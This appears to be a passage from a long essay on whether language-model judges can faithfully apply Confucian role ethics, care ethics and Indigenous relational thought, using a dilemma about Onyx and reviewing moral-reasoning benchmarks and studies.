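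A chapter of the *Xunzi* goes further, advising people to follow the Way rather than their ruler, and what is right rather than their father. It says a filial son disobeys if obeying would endanger his parents, disgrace them or require him to behave like an animal. When a student in the chapter assumes that a son who follows his father's orders is filial, Confucius calls the student small-minded and says that a father whose son argues with him will not stray from li.

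Mencius applied similar reasoning to kings. King Xuan of Qi, thinking of the overthrow of the tyrant Zhou, asked him whether a minister may kill his sovereign. Mencius answered that a man who mutilates humaneness and rightness is a mere fellow, and that he had heard of the execution of the fellow Zhou but not of the murder of a ruler. This is a severe application of the rectification of names, since Zhou had lost the title of ruler by failing to do a ruler's job. Wall and Choi (2025), in *Thinking Confucianism, Fast and Slow*, read the passage as making rebellion an obligation once a sovereign fails. That seems too strong, because Mencius justifies a past killing and doesn't say who may kill a future tyrant. Wall and Choi do acknowledge that he gives people no guideline for judging their sovereign.

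A child's criticism has limits. According to the *Book of Rites*, another of the classics, a minister who has remonstrated three times without success leaves the ruler's service, but a son in the same position follows his parents, weeping. A child can argue hard and still end up going along, at least if Xunzi's exceptions don't apply. So the stereotype of the obedient Confucian has some basis, and a faithful judge needs to know both texts.

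### How the stereotype spreads

Wall and Choi find that scholars in Korean studies often use "Confucian" as a stand-in for whatever they see as negative in Korea, such as authoritarianism, collectivism or patriarchy. Public commentators use the term even more loosely. They have blamed Confucianism for the 1997 financial crisis and the Sewol ferry disaster, and have also credited it with South Korea's economic success.

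Wall and Choi borrow the historian John Duncan's test that anyone who calls something Confucian should first show what is specifically Confucian about it. They note that women in Denmark earned on average 12.4% less than men in 2023 and ask what anyone would gain by calling this "Christian patriarchy". They are also surprised that writers trace South Korean hierarchy to Confucius rather than to the country's highly visible and hierarchical military.

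They then compared ten introductions to Korean Confucianism that a student might come across, including answers from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Copilot. They listed 86 figures, places, texts and ideas that at least two of the introductions mentioned, and 73 appeared in five or fewer. Only the Chinese philosopher Zhu Xi appeared in all ten. Filial piety was the most common idea, appearing in eight. This is good evidence that introductions differ on what matters most. It doesn't show how stereotyped the chatbots' answers were, because the totals combine them with the human-written introductions, and an introduction can mention filial piety without reducing it to obedience.

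Research on models can also use the label "Confucian" loosely. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave small models a menu of 37 moral theories and reasoning strategies, and measured which ones improved the models' answers to dilemmas in six languages. Contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between individuals, helped in Korean and Chinese. The researchers connect this result with a Confucian view of obligations as mutual contracts within relationships. But people don't become someone's child by agreement, and Ames and Rosemont reject the idea of separate individuals on which such contracts depend.

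Guidance about moral uncertainty lowered scores in both languages, which Lee and colleagues consider consistent with a Confucian emphasis on definite moral stances, although higher scores could have been attributed to Confucian modesty. Another of their results fits poorly with a shared Confucian outlook. Training a model on Chinese examples improved its Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training on Korean examples lowered its Chinese score by 0.4 points.

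### Which roles does Onyx hold?

Tlaie's dilemma mentions only one of Onyx's roles, that of a crucial member of a local project. A Confucian judge would also want to know about Onyx's other roles, as somebody's child and perhaps as a sibling, student and friend.

The *Analects* has a saying that fits Onyx's position as a child: while your parents are alive, do not travel far, and if you do travel, have a definite destination. A judge that quoted only the first half would keep Onyx at home, but the second half allows a journey with a definite destination. Onyx should tell their parents where they are going and when they will return, and if the parents are frail, arrange for someone to look after them. Learning, the subject of the first line of the *Analects*, also counts heavily in favour of going.

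Onyx owes the other project members reliability, which probably means keeping promises, training a successor and saying goodbye properly. Confucians traditionally list five relationships: ruler and minister, parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger sibling, and friends. A community project doesn't quite match any of them, so the judge has to reason by analogy and should acknowledge that.

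The others also have obligations to Onyx. Parents who act as parents care about their child's education. Mencius told a king that if a ruler treats his ministers as his hands and feet, they will treat him as their heart, but if he treats them as dogs and horses, they will treat him as a stranger. By analogy, project leaders who value Onyx only as labour weaken their claim to Onyx's loyalty.

Confucius advised people to counsel their friends loyally, guide them tactfully, and stop if they won't listen. Suppose the project is a well and Onyx has promised to help finish it. A friend who followed this advice might say: "You would learn a lot there, and I'd be proud of you. But you promised to help finish the well, and you haven't told your mother yet. Talk to her, and teach someone else to run the pump, before you buy a ticket. If the committee is only keeping you because nobody else wants the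 work, I'll tell them they're wrong."

Neither reply from the first section resembles this, but a judge that equated Confucianism with deference would still score the sacrifice reply highly.

Changing the facts of the case would reveal such a judge. Suppose Onyx's father orders Onyx to stay, in one version because he is seriously ill and in another because he wants Onyx's wages to pay his gambling debts. Xunzi's exception for orders that disgrace one's parents arguably covers the second order, but the deferential judge would treat both alike. If the father ordered Onyx to go, the judge would have to switch to the ambition reply, even though nothing about the project had changed.

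### What the tests of models measure

Nobody appears to have tested whether a model can judge by Confucian role ethics. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) uses scenarios in which roles conflict, but it is designed to measure models' sensitivity to context, not their fidelity to a tradition. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes learning role obligations inspired by ren as a topic for future research.

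Other benchmarks test knowledge of classical Chinese. *Fùxì* (2025) covers reading, translation, riddles and verse in set forms. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), twelve models searched the *Book of Han*, a history of the Han dynasty, for passages that echo the *Analects*. Experts confirmed 954 pairs, more than twice as many as the larger of two earlier surveys by scholars. But 68% of the candidate pairs were each found by only one model, so any single model would have missed many of them. Recognizing a quotation about remonstrance also doesn't show that a model can judge when a son should remonstrate.

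Chinese moral benchmarks mostly test present-day norms. *CMoralEval* (Yu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) has 30,388 multiple-choice questions drawn from a television programme about morality, newspapers and academic papers, with ChatGPT helping to write the scenes and options. Its five principles come from Confucianism and other traditional sources: goodness, filial piety, ritual, diligence and innovation. Only 12% of the questions concern family morality, while 43% concern professional ethics. In one family question, the wrong answer is for a grandmother not to teach the children to cook. The benchmark's definition of filial piety unites it with loyalty to the ruler and love of country, but in the story of the sheep a son's duty to his father conflicts with the governor's idea of justice.

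The scores from 2024 are now mostly out of date. Yu and colleagues tested 26 Chinese models, and most scored close to the one in three expected from guessing. *C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports 81.5% for Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, though it uses its own scoring procedure. Models have evidently become much better at choosing the option that the benchmark's student annotators and expert reviewers approved, but the scores do not show whether they have become better at applying Xunzi.

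Wu and colleagues have also compiled 257,609 rules of conduct, which are even further from Confucius's teachings. They organised the rules under China's official "core socialist values", and some of the rules endorse communism. More than a quarter of the rules in the initial collection came from English-language datasets, which a model had filtered to fit the official values. Wu and colleagues are open about this scope, but it would be a mistake for others to call a model Confucian because its answers matched the rules.

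Chinese models also aren't necessarily more Confucian than Western ones. Wu and colleagues gave 17 Chinese and Western models 10,998 dilemmas based on conflicting rules, and at least one model disagreed with the others in 65.4% of them. In one dilemma, a child's wishes conflicted with parental authority. The Chinese models Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek sided with the child, as did GPT-4o and Llama, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-3.5-Turbo sided with the parents. Wu and colleagues selected this single example, but it is the opposite of what one would expect from the stereotype of Confucian obedience.

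*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared DeepSeek with Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. In Mandarin dilemmas about institutions, DeepSeek rated the behaviour as less acceptable than the Western models did, with a mean rating of 2.36 against 2.84. In Mandarin dilemmas between individuals, it was more lenient, at 2.12 against 1.79, though this gap nearly disappeared in another of the paper's studies. The paper suggests that content moderation in DeepSeek's Mandarin training explains the pattern better than a general difference in outlook.

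Evidence that Chinese models are more collectivist is weak too. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which argues that US values persist in Chinese models, reports that one study finding them more collectivist used 30 Chinese university students to represent Western people. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Yuan and colleagues in which models chose the community over the individual in 72% of cases and truth over loyalty in 93%. A judge with those leanings might look Confucian when it graded Onyx's replies, but it would probably agree with the governor, and not Confucius, that a son was right to testify against his father for stealing a sheep.

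*PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to using a model as a judge of Confucianism, though its purpose was to make models express several values at once. It represented Confucianism by four values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory: benevolence, conformity, tradition and security. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored responses from 1 to 5 for how well they reflected all four values together.

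Benevolence is a reasonable stand-in for ren, but none of the four values obviously covers remonstrance. Schwartz defines conformity as restraining impulses that might upset other people or violate social expectations. Jiang and colleagues assigned self-direction, which includes independent thought, to modern liberalism. This does little harm in a study of how to balance values. But if someone reused the four values as a rubric for Confucianism, the sacrifice reply would score well, and Onyx's friend would lose marks for offering to tell the committee that it was wrong.

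## Care ethics: attending to particular needs, and why a high "care" score is not enough

Psychologists already measure something they call "Care", but they mean sensitivity to suffering, and plenty of people who hate suffering don't accept care ethics. The shared name makes it even more tempting to replace care ethics with a set of psychological values, as Jiang and colleagues did with Confucianism.

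Care ethics is also a useful comparison for the other three traditions because most of its founding texts are in English and easy to find. If a model judge gets care ethics wrong, we can't simply blame a shortage of text.

### Amy, Jake and Kohlberg's stages

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral development by asking people about dilemmas. In the best known, a man called Heinz can't afford a drug that would save his dying wife, the druggist refuses to lower the price, and Heinz must decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg cared less about people's answers than about their reasons, which he sorted into six stages. At the first two stages, people think about punishment and their own interests. At stage three they want to help and please those around them, and at stage four they want to uphold law and social order. At stage five they appeal to a social contract, and at stage six to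 universal ethical principles.

Kohlberg derived these stages from a study of boys and men. When he later compared the sexes, women typically scored at stage three and men at stage four. EBSCO's *Women's psychology according to Carol Gilligan* suggests that the sample may explain this difference, since he compared working men with their wives, who led very different lives. Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, thought the scale was at fault. *In a Different Voice* (Gilligan, 1985) took up other researchers' doubts about the step from stage three to stage four. That step ranks society's rules above concern for particular people, so a woman who kept reasoning about the people involved would appear to have stopped developing.

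*Images of Relationship* (Gilligan, 2005), a reprinted chapter of Gilligan's 1982 book, describes two eleven-year-olds who illustrate the problem. Both were asked whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife's life. Jake said he should, because a life is worth more than money, and called the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans". Amy said Heinz shouldn't steal it, but his wife shouldn't die either. She reasoned that if he went to jail, his wife might fall ill again and have nobody to get her more of the drug. Amy wanted Heinz and the druggist to talk until they found another way, perhaps with Heinz paying later. As the interviewer kept repeating the question, she became less sure of herself. She scored a full stage below Jake.

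Gilligan argues that Amy was answering a different question. Amy assumed that Heinz had to do something, and was considering whether stealing was the right thing to do. She may have been too hopeful about the druggist, who had already refused, but Kohlberg's scale couldn't distinguish a hopeful plan from a failure to reason.

Gilligan chose these children to show a problem of interpretation, not to prove that girls and boys think differently. In later lectures, *The ethic of care* (Gilligan, 2013), she described care as a human ethic that only a patriarchal society treats as feminine. The question for a model judge is whether it would recognise Amy's answer as moral reasoning at all, not how many girls reason like her.

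### The carer and the cared-for

Nel Noddings, a philosopher of education, turned this kind of reasoning into a theory. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* explains, her 1984 book *Caring* describes a relationship between a carer, or "one-caring", and a "cared-for". The carer tries to receive the other person on that person's own terms, without projecting her own wishes onto them, which Noddings calls engrossment. In *Care Ethics, Caregiving and Global Caring*, she describes the carer as putting her own projects aside to listen for the need that the other person expresses. What the carer hears then moves her to respond, which Noddings calls motivational displacement. The cared-for also has obligations, which differ from the carer's.

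This account is hard to turn into a rubric. Noddings rejected universal principles for deciding what to do, and a model judge that reads a single reply can't listen to the people involved. It can, however, check whether the reply includes an attempt to find out what people need or relies on assumptions about their needs.

The judge would also have to take sides in several disputes. Noddings first held that we have much weaker obligations to distant people whose response can never reach us. She later accepted a stronger duty to care *about* them, but still denied that anyone can care *for* everybody. Diemut Bubeck limits care to face-to-face help with needs that people can't meet themselves, so on her definition nobody can care for themselves. Other care ethicists disagree. If Onyx's neighbours could do the project's work themselves, Bubeck would say Onyx provides a service rather than care.

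The care ethicist Virginia Held describes care as both a form of labour and an ideal for judging how people act. She thinks care describes a relationship between people more than an individual's disposition. Michael Slote equates care with an empathetic motive. A judge following Slote would look for empathy in a reply to Onyx, while one following Held would look at how the reply would lead the people involved to treat one another.

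### Who decides what is needed, and who does the work

The political scientist Joan Tronto divides care into four elements, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as follows. *Attentiveness* means noticing that someone has a need. *Responsibility* means being willing to do something about it. *Competence* is the skill of meeting it well. *Responsiveness* means considering how the people receiving care see their own position, and recognising that carers can abuse their power.

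Noddings thinks good care institutions resemble families. Tronto (2010), in *Creating Caring Institutions*, disagrees because family members mostly know, without discussing it, who is in charge, what the care is for and how each person likes things done. A nursing home or a community project has to discuss these questions openly. Tronto also warns of paternalism, where carers assume they know better than the people they look after, and parochialism, where they favour those closest to them.

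She also thinks an institution that treats needs as fixed will probably get them wrong and do harm. Experts can misread what people need or pursue their own agendas. Asking people what they need isn't enough either, because others can manipulate or distort the needs that disadvantaged people express. This complicates Noddings's advice to listen for the expressed need.

The needs of caregivers matter as well. Tronto calls it "privileged irresponsibility" when well-off people can buy care, leave the work to others and never have to worry about whether it was good.

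### Applying the four elements to Onyx

Suppose Onyx's project delivers hot meals to neighbours who can't leave home. Tlaie's dilemma includes community members' feelings but not what the people who eat the meals think. Attentiveness would mean asking them. They might manage well with three deliveries a week, or Onyx might be the only visitor who notices when somebody is ill. Attentiveness would also mean asking Onyx, who may be longing to study or may just be exhausted.

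Responsibility concerns who should do the work from now on. Onyx has always done it, but that doesn't mean Onyx always must. According to the ambition reply, the community can find someone else. It doesn't specify who, and that person could easily be a younger sister who isn't free to refuse. The sacrifice reply also lets people avoid responsibility, because neighbours with time and a car can go on leaving everything to Onyx.

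Competence requires a real handover, in which the replacement learns who is diabetic and who needs a minute to reach the door. Responsiveness requires somebody to check, a few weeks later, whether the new arrangement suits the people who eat the meals and the people who deliver them, and to ask how Onyx is, whether or not Onyx has left. A verdict of "stay" or "go" comes too early to include any of this.

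Amy came close to answering Onyx's question. The interviewer asked both children how to choose when responsibility to yourself conflicts with responsibility to others. Jake said to give three-fourths to yourself and one-fourth to the others. Amy said it depends. She thought it might be better to do what you want if the others could get somebody else to do the job, but that the choice was harder if the person was someone you loved. A rubric that rewarded decisiveness would score Jake's answer higher, even though Amy's considers what matters most in Onyx's case, whether anyone else can do the work.

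### Warmth and self-sacrifice

The first caricature of care ethics is that it means being nice. Here are two more illustrative replies to Onyx.

The warm reply reads, "This must be such a painful decision, and it shows how much you love your community. Be gentle with yourself. Whatever you choose, the people who care about you will understand."

*The practical reply:* Ask the people who get the meals which deliveries they can't do without. See whether your cousin will drive the van, and make sure someone pays for it. Ask the college if you can start in January. Phone after a month to hear how it's going.

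The warm reply uses the vocabulary of care but identifies nobody's needs. The practical reply is rather brusque, but it covers most of what Tronto asks for. In Utne Reader's *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, Tronto describes the common idea that care is an extra added to a task, as when a more caring nurse chats with his patients before bedtime. She thinks we can and must say more explicitly what good care involves. Tone does matter, since a carer who is always curt may stop people from saying what they need, but a judge that preferred the warm reply would be scoring manners rather than attention to needs.

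The second caricature treats care as endless self-sacrifice. Gilligan interviewed 29 women who were considering abortion and described three levels of reasoning. At the first, a woman thinks about her own survival. At the second, she believes that being good means sacrificing herself for others. At the third, she counts herself among the people she mustn't hurt. One 25-year-old had wanted her baby but had an abortion for the sake of her lover and his family. She presented it as a sacrifice, then blamed him and damaged the relationship she had been trying to save. Onyx could similarly stay for the neighbours' sake and come to resent them.

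On this account, the sacrifice reply belongs to the second level, which people can outgrow. Some critics doubt that care ethics avoids self-sacrifice so easily, and call it a "slave morality", Nietzsche's term for a moral code in which oppressed people turn their own subservience into a virtue. The objection has some force against an ethic that praises caring without asking who cares for whom. Noddings's carer is also easy to misread, because she puts her own projects aside and readers may forget that she does so only temporarily. So this caricature, like that of the obedient Confucian, has some basis in the texts. A faithful judge would know the objection and wouldn't give extra marks for suffering.

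### Ranking Care first

In Moral Foundations Theory, a framework from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, Care is one of five kinds of moral concern, alongside Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Purity. It covers sensitivity to suffering, kindness and protection. A utilitarian who wanted to reduce all pain could score high on Care. So could a doctor who overruled every patient for their own good, which is what Tronto means by paternalism. A high score doesn't show whether someone pays attention to particular relationships, asks people what they need, or notices who does the work of caring.

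In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five other models to rank the five foundations by ethical importance. Seven put Care first and Fairness second, while Gemini reversed the two. All eight put Purity last.

The models then faced several classic dilemmas, including one about a lifeboat with room for only eight of its nine occupants. GPT-5, Mistral and Grok, which had all ranked Care first, left behind the elderly grandmother. Four other models left the artist, and Claude left an able-bodied sailor. GPT-5's main reason was immediate usefulness for survival, and Mistral's was expected contribution. These reasons are defensible in an emergency, but they count a person's dependence against her, whereas care ethics starts from the fact that everyone is dependent at some point. The comparison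 isn't entirely fair, because the models had to choose a victim and a care ethicist might refuse to.

All eight models also said, when pressed, that Heinz was justified in stealing the drug. GPT-5 gave the same reason as Jake, that life outweighs property. None settled on Amy's answer, but this version of the dilemma left little room for it because Heinz has already exhausted the lawful alternatives. As Neuman and colleagues acknowledge, the models were probably trained on many discussions of Heinz, so their answers may be closer to summaries than to fresh judgements.

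Neuman and colleagues also asked each model what percentage of its difficult moral decisions fell at each of Kohlberg's stages. The models placed most of their own reasoning at stages five and six and spread human reasoning more widely across the scale. This is weak evidence of moral competence because it is a self-description, and a model trained on text about Kohlberg can rate itself at the stages he ranks highest. It is even weaker evidence of care ethics. If Gilligan is right, the scale gives lower scores to reasoning about particular relationships, so a care ethicist could score low for doing it well. A high score doesn't rule out care ethics, though, because Gilligan's own third level includes a universal condemnation of exploitation and hurt, which Kohlberg might have placed near the top.

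The models' manner may be more revealing. They apologised for their limitations, praised the question, and often ended by asking what the user thought. Neuman and colleagues think the caution and politeness probably come from the training that turns a model into an assistant. Asking for the user's view is attentive only if the answer can change the advice. A model with the same training might mistake this manner for care when it judges other models.

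Rankings like these are popular because they are easy to collect. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, argues that they focus on what models value and seldom test whether models can apply a moral norm to a case. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Nunes and colleagues that found gaps between models' abstract principles and their concrete judgements, so what a model values may not show how it will judge a case.

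### When the wrongdoer is a friend

A better test would vary the relationship and see how the answers change. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* does this with a case much like the stolen sheep in the *Analects*. Someone witnesses a fraud, a burglary or an assault, and the wrongdoer is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. The crimes have four levels of severity, from shoving someone in a hallway to beating them until they need hospital care. The researchers asked six models whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. The models had to answer each of the 1,296 prompts with yes or no and a short reason.

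Closeness to the wrongdoer reduced reporting on all three questions, but by very different amounts. Asked what is right, the models favoured reporting in more than 90% of cases on average, and the relationship made almost no difference. When they predicted what people do, reporting fell to about 50%, and it dropped sharply as the wrongdoer became closer to the witness. When they made the decision themselves, they again chose reporting in more than 90% of cases, in line with their answers about what is right. When a best friend had broken into a house, o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered that reporting was right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act, but predicted that loyalty would stop people from reporting the friend.

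The models can evidently describe how relationships affect people, but they treat this mostly as a fact about human behaviour and give it little weight in deciding what is right. The paper suggests that this may be a culturally selective way to judge, but it isn't clearly a failure by the standards of care ethics, because the victim of an assault has needs too, and going easy on a relative could be what Tronto calls parochialism. A care ethicist would want to know whether the victim is safe, why the friend was stealing, and whether the witness could get the friend to return the goods. Yes-or-no questions leave no room for such details, so Amy would have had as much trouble with them as she had with Kohlberg's.

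The researchers also measured Care by counting words in the models' reasons. Care words were the most common moral words, at about 2.2 per answer. But the Care words found include "assault", "punched", "victim" and "violence", so a model could raise its Care score just by restating the crime. The researchers found the same patterns with a trained classifier, which makes it less likely that long answers distorted the counts. But the classifier also measured the Care foundation rather than care ethics.

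In a pilot study, four members of the research team judged 80 of the cases and selected the moral foundations that applied. The models' emphasis on Loyalty broadly matched theirs, with a correlation of about 0.7. For Care the correlation was about −0.54, so the models tended to stress Care more in cases where the team members stressed it less. Four team members are too few to show how people in general see these cases, but the result is another reason to distrust a Care score. The two sets of judgments also differed in kind, because the team members decided whether someone *should* report the crime, while the models predicted whether people *would*.

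The researchers also acknowledge that they used English prompts, a mainly Western scheme of moral foundations and a single type of dilemma, in which most people expect a serious crime to be reported. They didn't collect data on what people do in these situations. The paper is inconsistent about whether each prompt ran three times or once, which makes it hard to tell how much the answers vary by chance. The gap between 90% and 50% is large enough that most of these problems wouldn't eliminate it.

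### A tradition with plenty of text

Neither of these studies asked a model to judge by care ethics. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) included care ethics among its prompts, but mainly to see whether such prompts improve models' answers on existing benchmarks. No published test appears to compare a model judge's verdicts with those of care ethicists.

Such a test would be worth running alongside one for Ubuntu, because much more text is available on care ethics. Gilligan's book has appeared in eighteen languages, and even a short web page such as the Kyoto Prize's *Carol Gilligan* (2025) mentions her criticism of conventional psychology. If a judge preferred the warm reply to the practical one in the care test, and the sacrifice reply to one in which the neighbours help Onyx to go in the Ubuntu test, adding more books about Ubuntu to its training data might not be enough.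 If it made only the second mistake, scarce text would be a more plausible explanation.

The comparison is complicated because slogans about care may outnumber the theory, as with Ubuntu. Hospitals, insurers and customer-service departments often write about care but rarely discuss who does the work of caring.

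## Indigenous relational thought: many peoples, land, and authority over knowledge

No single Indigenous ethic exists, so telling a model to judge by "Indigenous ethics" is a mistake. The label covers peoples as far apart as the Lakota of the North American plains, the Māori of Aotearoa New Zealand and the Aboriginal peoples of Australia. Unlike Confucians, who disagree about books they have all read, the Lakota and the Māori have no shared foundational texts.

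In *Making Kin with the Machines*, Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, and stress that none of the four speaks for their own community, let alone for Indigenous peoples in general. They think that many peoples of North America and the Pacific put relationships first, including relationships with animals, plants, rocks and wind, but that these ways of thinking don't treat generalisation as a higher form of understanding. In their account, knowledge comes from a particular territory and helps people to live well there, which makes it hard to write a general rubric.

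Lewis (2020) took the same position in the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper*. He collected guidelines, essays, artworks and poems from two workshops in Hawaiʻi, and the contributors deliberately kept this mixture so that nobody would mistake it for a single Indigenous perspective.

Some Indigenous scholars generalise across peoples. Shawn Wilson, who is Opaskwayak Cree, speaks of "indigenous ontology" (an account of what exists) in the singular. A judge could fairly cite him for the claim that relationships make up reality, but the citation wouldn't show what any particular Māori family believes.

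### Taro, record players and stones

Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian, wrote the Hawaiian part of the essay on kinship with machines. It centres on *pono*, which she translates as correct, harmonious, balanced and beneficial. She explains it through the story of Hāloa, the stillborn child of the sky father Wākea and his daughter. *Kalo*, or taro, the main food of the Hawaiian people, grew from Hāloa's buried body. A second child received the same name, and the elder brother, as kalo, has fed the family ever since. Hawaiians still avoid arguing at meals that include poi, which is made from kalo.

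Arista concludes that people can assess the quality of life only through the health of both land and people. She also thinks it makes little sense to "reduce pono to a measure of one". She mainly objects to putting individuals before relationships, but a score out of ten would have a similar problem.

Archer Pechawis wrote the Cree part, which is about *wahkohtowin*, the state of being related to others. Plains Cree grammar sorts everything into animate and inanimate, but the categories don't match biology. A record player is animate and a radio isn't, while some toys become animate when a child plays with them. Animate and inanimate things both have a place in the circle of kinship. A model that translated "animate" as "alive" would therefore misread the grammar, and if it gave moral weight only to living things, it would misread the ethics too.

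Suzanne Kite, who is Lakota, writes that her grandfather describes stones as ancestors that see, know and want to help. She also describes the *huŋká* ceremony, which makes two people relatives. Anyone who wants to take part should first consider whether they can provide the feasts, and should give away their possessions for the occasion. Becoming relatives this way is expensive, which the phrase "We are all related" may not convey on its own.

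### Relational accountability

Wilson tried to convey his view of reality in a lecture, the University of Ottawa's *Building Relationships with Indigenous Knowledge* (2022). He asked his listeners to close their eyes and imagine two points of light joined by a string. He had them keep adding points, each joined by a string to every other, until the strings filled their view and they could barely notice the points, and then he said that reality is the strings.

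Wilson then moves from what exists to how to act, saying that building a relationship makes you accountable to it, as having a child makes you accountable for the child. Metz would object that facts about what exists can't tell us on their own how we ought to behave, and some relationships are cruel. But Wilson brings in values separately when he says he hopes that nice people will want relationships that are equitable, respectful, reciprocal and responsible.

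In *Research Is Ceremony*, Wilson holds researchers accountable for every stage of their work, from which topic they choose to how they present the results, so accuracy is only one of their obligations.

Nicholas Reo, a member of the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians, gives relational accountability a more specific meaning by connecting it with *inawendiwin*, an Anishnaabe teaching about relating to one another and to all of creation (*Inawendiwin and Relational Accountability in Anishnaabeg Studies*, 2019). He holds himself accountable to the whole community where he works, and potentially to its plants and animals. He admits that it isn't always clear to whom he is accountable, and says the answer depends on the nation and sometimes on the family.

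### Could a machine be a relative?

Lewis and colleagues replied to a manifesto by the technologist Joi Ito, who had approved of designing AI around human well-being. They thought this approach still put humans at the centre, and proposed bringing AI into the circle of relationships that already includes animals and stones.

Indigenous people disagree about whether AI can be kin, and a model could easily caricature their views as "Indigenous people regard AI as kin". When Pechawis suggested the idea at a dinner party in early 2018, most of his guests, mainly Native people from several nations, opposed it, some vehemently. One wrote to him afterwards that AI had so far been an exploitative, capitalist technology. Keith Goulet, a Cree language keeper, was more open to the idea and said a younger AI would be *nisîmis*, my younger brother or sister. But he would accept an AI as a relative only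 with a proviso, and pointed out that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild. He also thought many Cree people would reject the idea outright.

Kite holds that anyone who forms a relationship with AI also forms one with the stones mined to make it. She therefore points to the mines instead of arguing about which entities deserve relationships.

Even if a machine could be a relative, that wouldn't make it a judge, just as a small child belongs to a family but doesn't settle the family's disputes. Pechawis imagines self-aware machines that learn an Indigenous language and whose hosts might then invite them to ceremonies, but a commercial model that grades thousands of answers has no such hosts.

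### When a true statement is a wrong

Under many Indigenous rules about knowledge, sharing accurate information can wrong a person, a family or a whole people with a claim to it, much as a doctor wrongs a patient by reading out their diagnosis in a crowded waiting room. The contributors to Lewis's position paper use the word *protocol* for guidelines on starting and maintaining relationships, including rules about how people use, record and pass on traditional knowledge. Their guidelines let each community decide when to share its data and when to protect it, a principle also found in Indigenous rules on data governance.

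Whether something is appropriate sometimes depends on the occasion. A sound criticism of a cousin's plan, for example, is out of place while there is poi on the table. It can also depend on who is present, as Reo found when he used Anishnaabe ceremonies in mixed research teams. Some Indigenous people don't want to include non-Indigenous colleagues in their spiritual practices.

In the University of Ottawa lecture, Wilson goes further and describes knowledge as alive. In his account, people hold it in relationships but don't own it, and it can choose not to reveal itself. Someone may hear an elder's story as entertainment, find a moral in it later, and understand it properly only after twenty years. Readers who doubt that knowledge can choose anything can still accept that having the words of a story, as a language model does at best, doesn't mean understanding it or having the right to explain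 it.

The history of the term "relational accountability" includes cases in which researchers withheld or delayed unfavourable findings. In *Relational Accountability to All Our Relations*, Wilson and Wilson describe ten First Nations graduate students who spent the summer of 1998 studying education in unfamiliar Indigenous communities across six Canadian provinces. The students found both successes and problems but would not report the problems. "If I report about the negative things, I am reporting about myself," one explained. An earlier student set aside her nearly finished master's thesis for two years because it showed First Nations communities in a bad light. She defended it only when she could present the material in a way that honoured everyone involved.

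The students weren't worried that their findings were false. An obvious objection is that silence could hide a school's failure from the parents who most need to know about it. Wilson and Wilson partly anticipate this when they say that Indigenous researchers remain powerless until they can use the negative to offer solutions to their communities. The thesis also came out eventually, so relational accountability can delay a true statement or change where it is made without suppressing it forever, although the students sounded firmer than that in 1998.

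### What this asks of a judge

A model judge usually sees only a text. Suppose an elder with permission to describe a ceremony gives an account of it, and a tourist who overheard the elder submits the same account word for word. The judge can't tell the two accounts apart, so it has no basis for scoring them differently. The people who hold the ceremony might welcome the elder's account and regard the tourist's as theft. Teaching the model more about the ceremony wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the speaker.

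A faithful judge would therefore first need to identify which people's ethics it is applying and whose account it is using. It would look for obligations to land, animals and ancestors, which a rubric listing only human "stakeholders" would leave out. It would also need a way to decline, which the usual 1-to-10 template lacks. A researcher could easily add a "cannot judge" option and require a reason.

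A judge can also fail by declining to answer. If it refused every question about Indigenous peoples, it would avoid mistakes but ignore authors who want a wide audience. Arista ran a Facebook project called "365 Days of Aloha" because the tourist industry had reduced *aloha* to love, hello and goodbye. She posted songs, chants and proverbs, and asked people to correct her errors. A competent judge would use material like this but decline to discuss a private ceremony. Researchers could test whether a judge makes this distinction by giving it both kinds of material.

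Indigenous authors don't all reject the idea of a machine that judges conduct. In a short story in the position paper, Michael Running Wolf, who is Northern Cheyenne, imagines a sovereign Hawaiian "Queendom" that requires all visitors to use an AI guide. The guide teaches them the islands' history and norms, and social credit scores encourage them to behave respectfully. The Queendom itself decides what counts as respect, whereas no Indigenous nation has given today's model judges a comparable mandate.

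### Onyx on the marsh

Suppose Onyx belongs to an Anishnaabe nation on the Great Lakes, and the project is to restore a coastal marsh that an introduced hybrid cattail has transformed. Reo has worked on this problem. His article is about how researchers should treat Indigenous nations, so applying it to whether Onyx should study abroad takes some extrapolation.

According to Reo, relationships that follow inawendiwin respect both the individual and the integrity of the collective. This counts against the ambition reply and the sacrifice reply, since each addresses only one of these.

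Reo once planned a project for over a year with tribal staff he knew well and assumed that the Tribal Council knew about it and approved. When he arrived with his collaborators, elected officials took him aside and asked why they had only just heard of it. Onyx could make the same mistake by telling close friends about the offer and assuming that everyone else would understand. Nothing in the article suggests that a council may forbid a member to study, but Onyx should tell the people responsible for the project before making arrangements.

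Reo's other mistake was to let a relationship lapse. He had worked with Bay Mills Community College for nearly ten years, but after two failed grant applications he stopped discussing their plans. He now thinks they could have achieved some of the most important aims without much money, and that inawendiwin requires commitment regardless of funding. By this standard, someone who leaves for a few years wouldn't necessarily be betraying the relationship, but might be if they then went silent.

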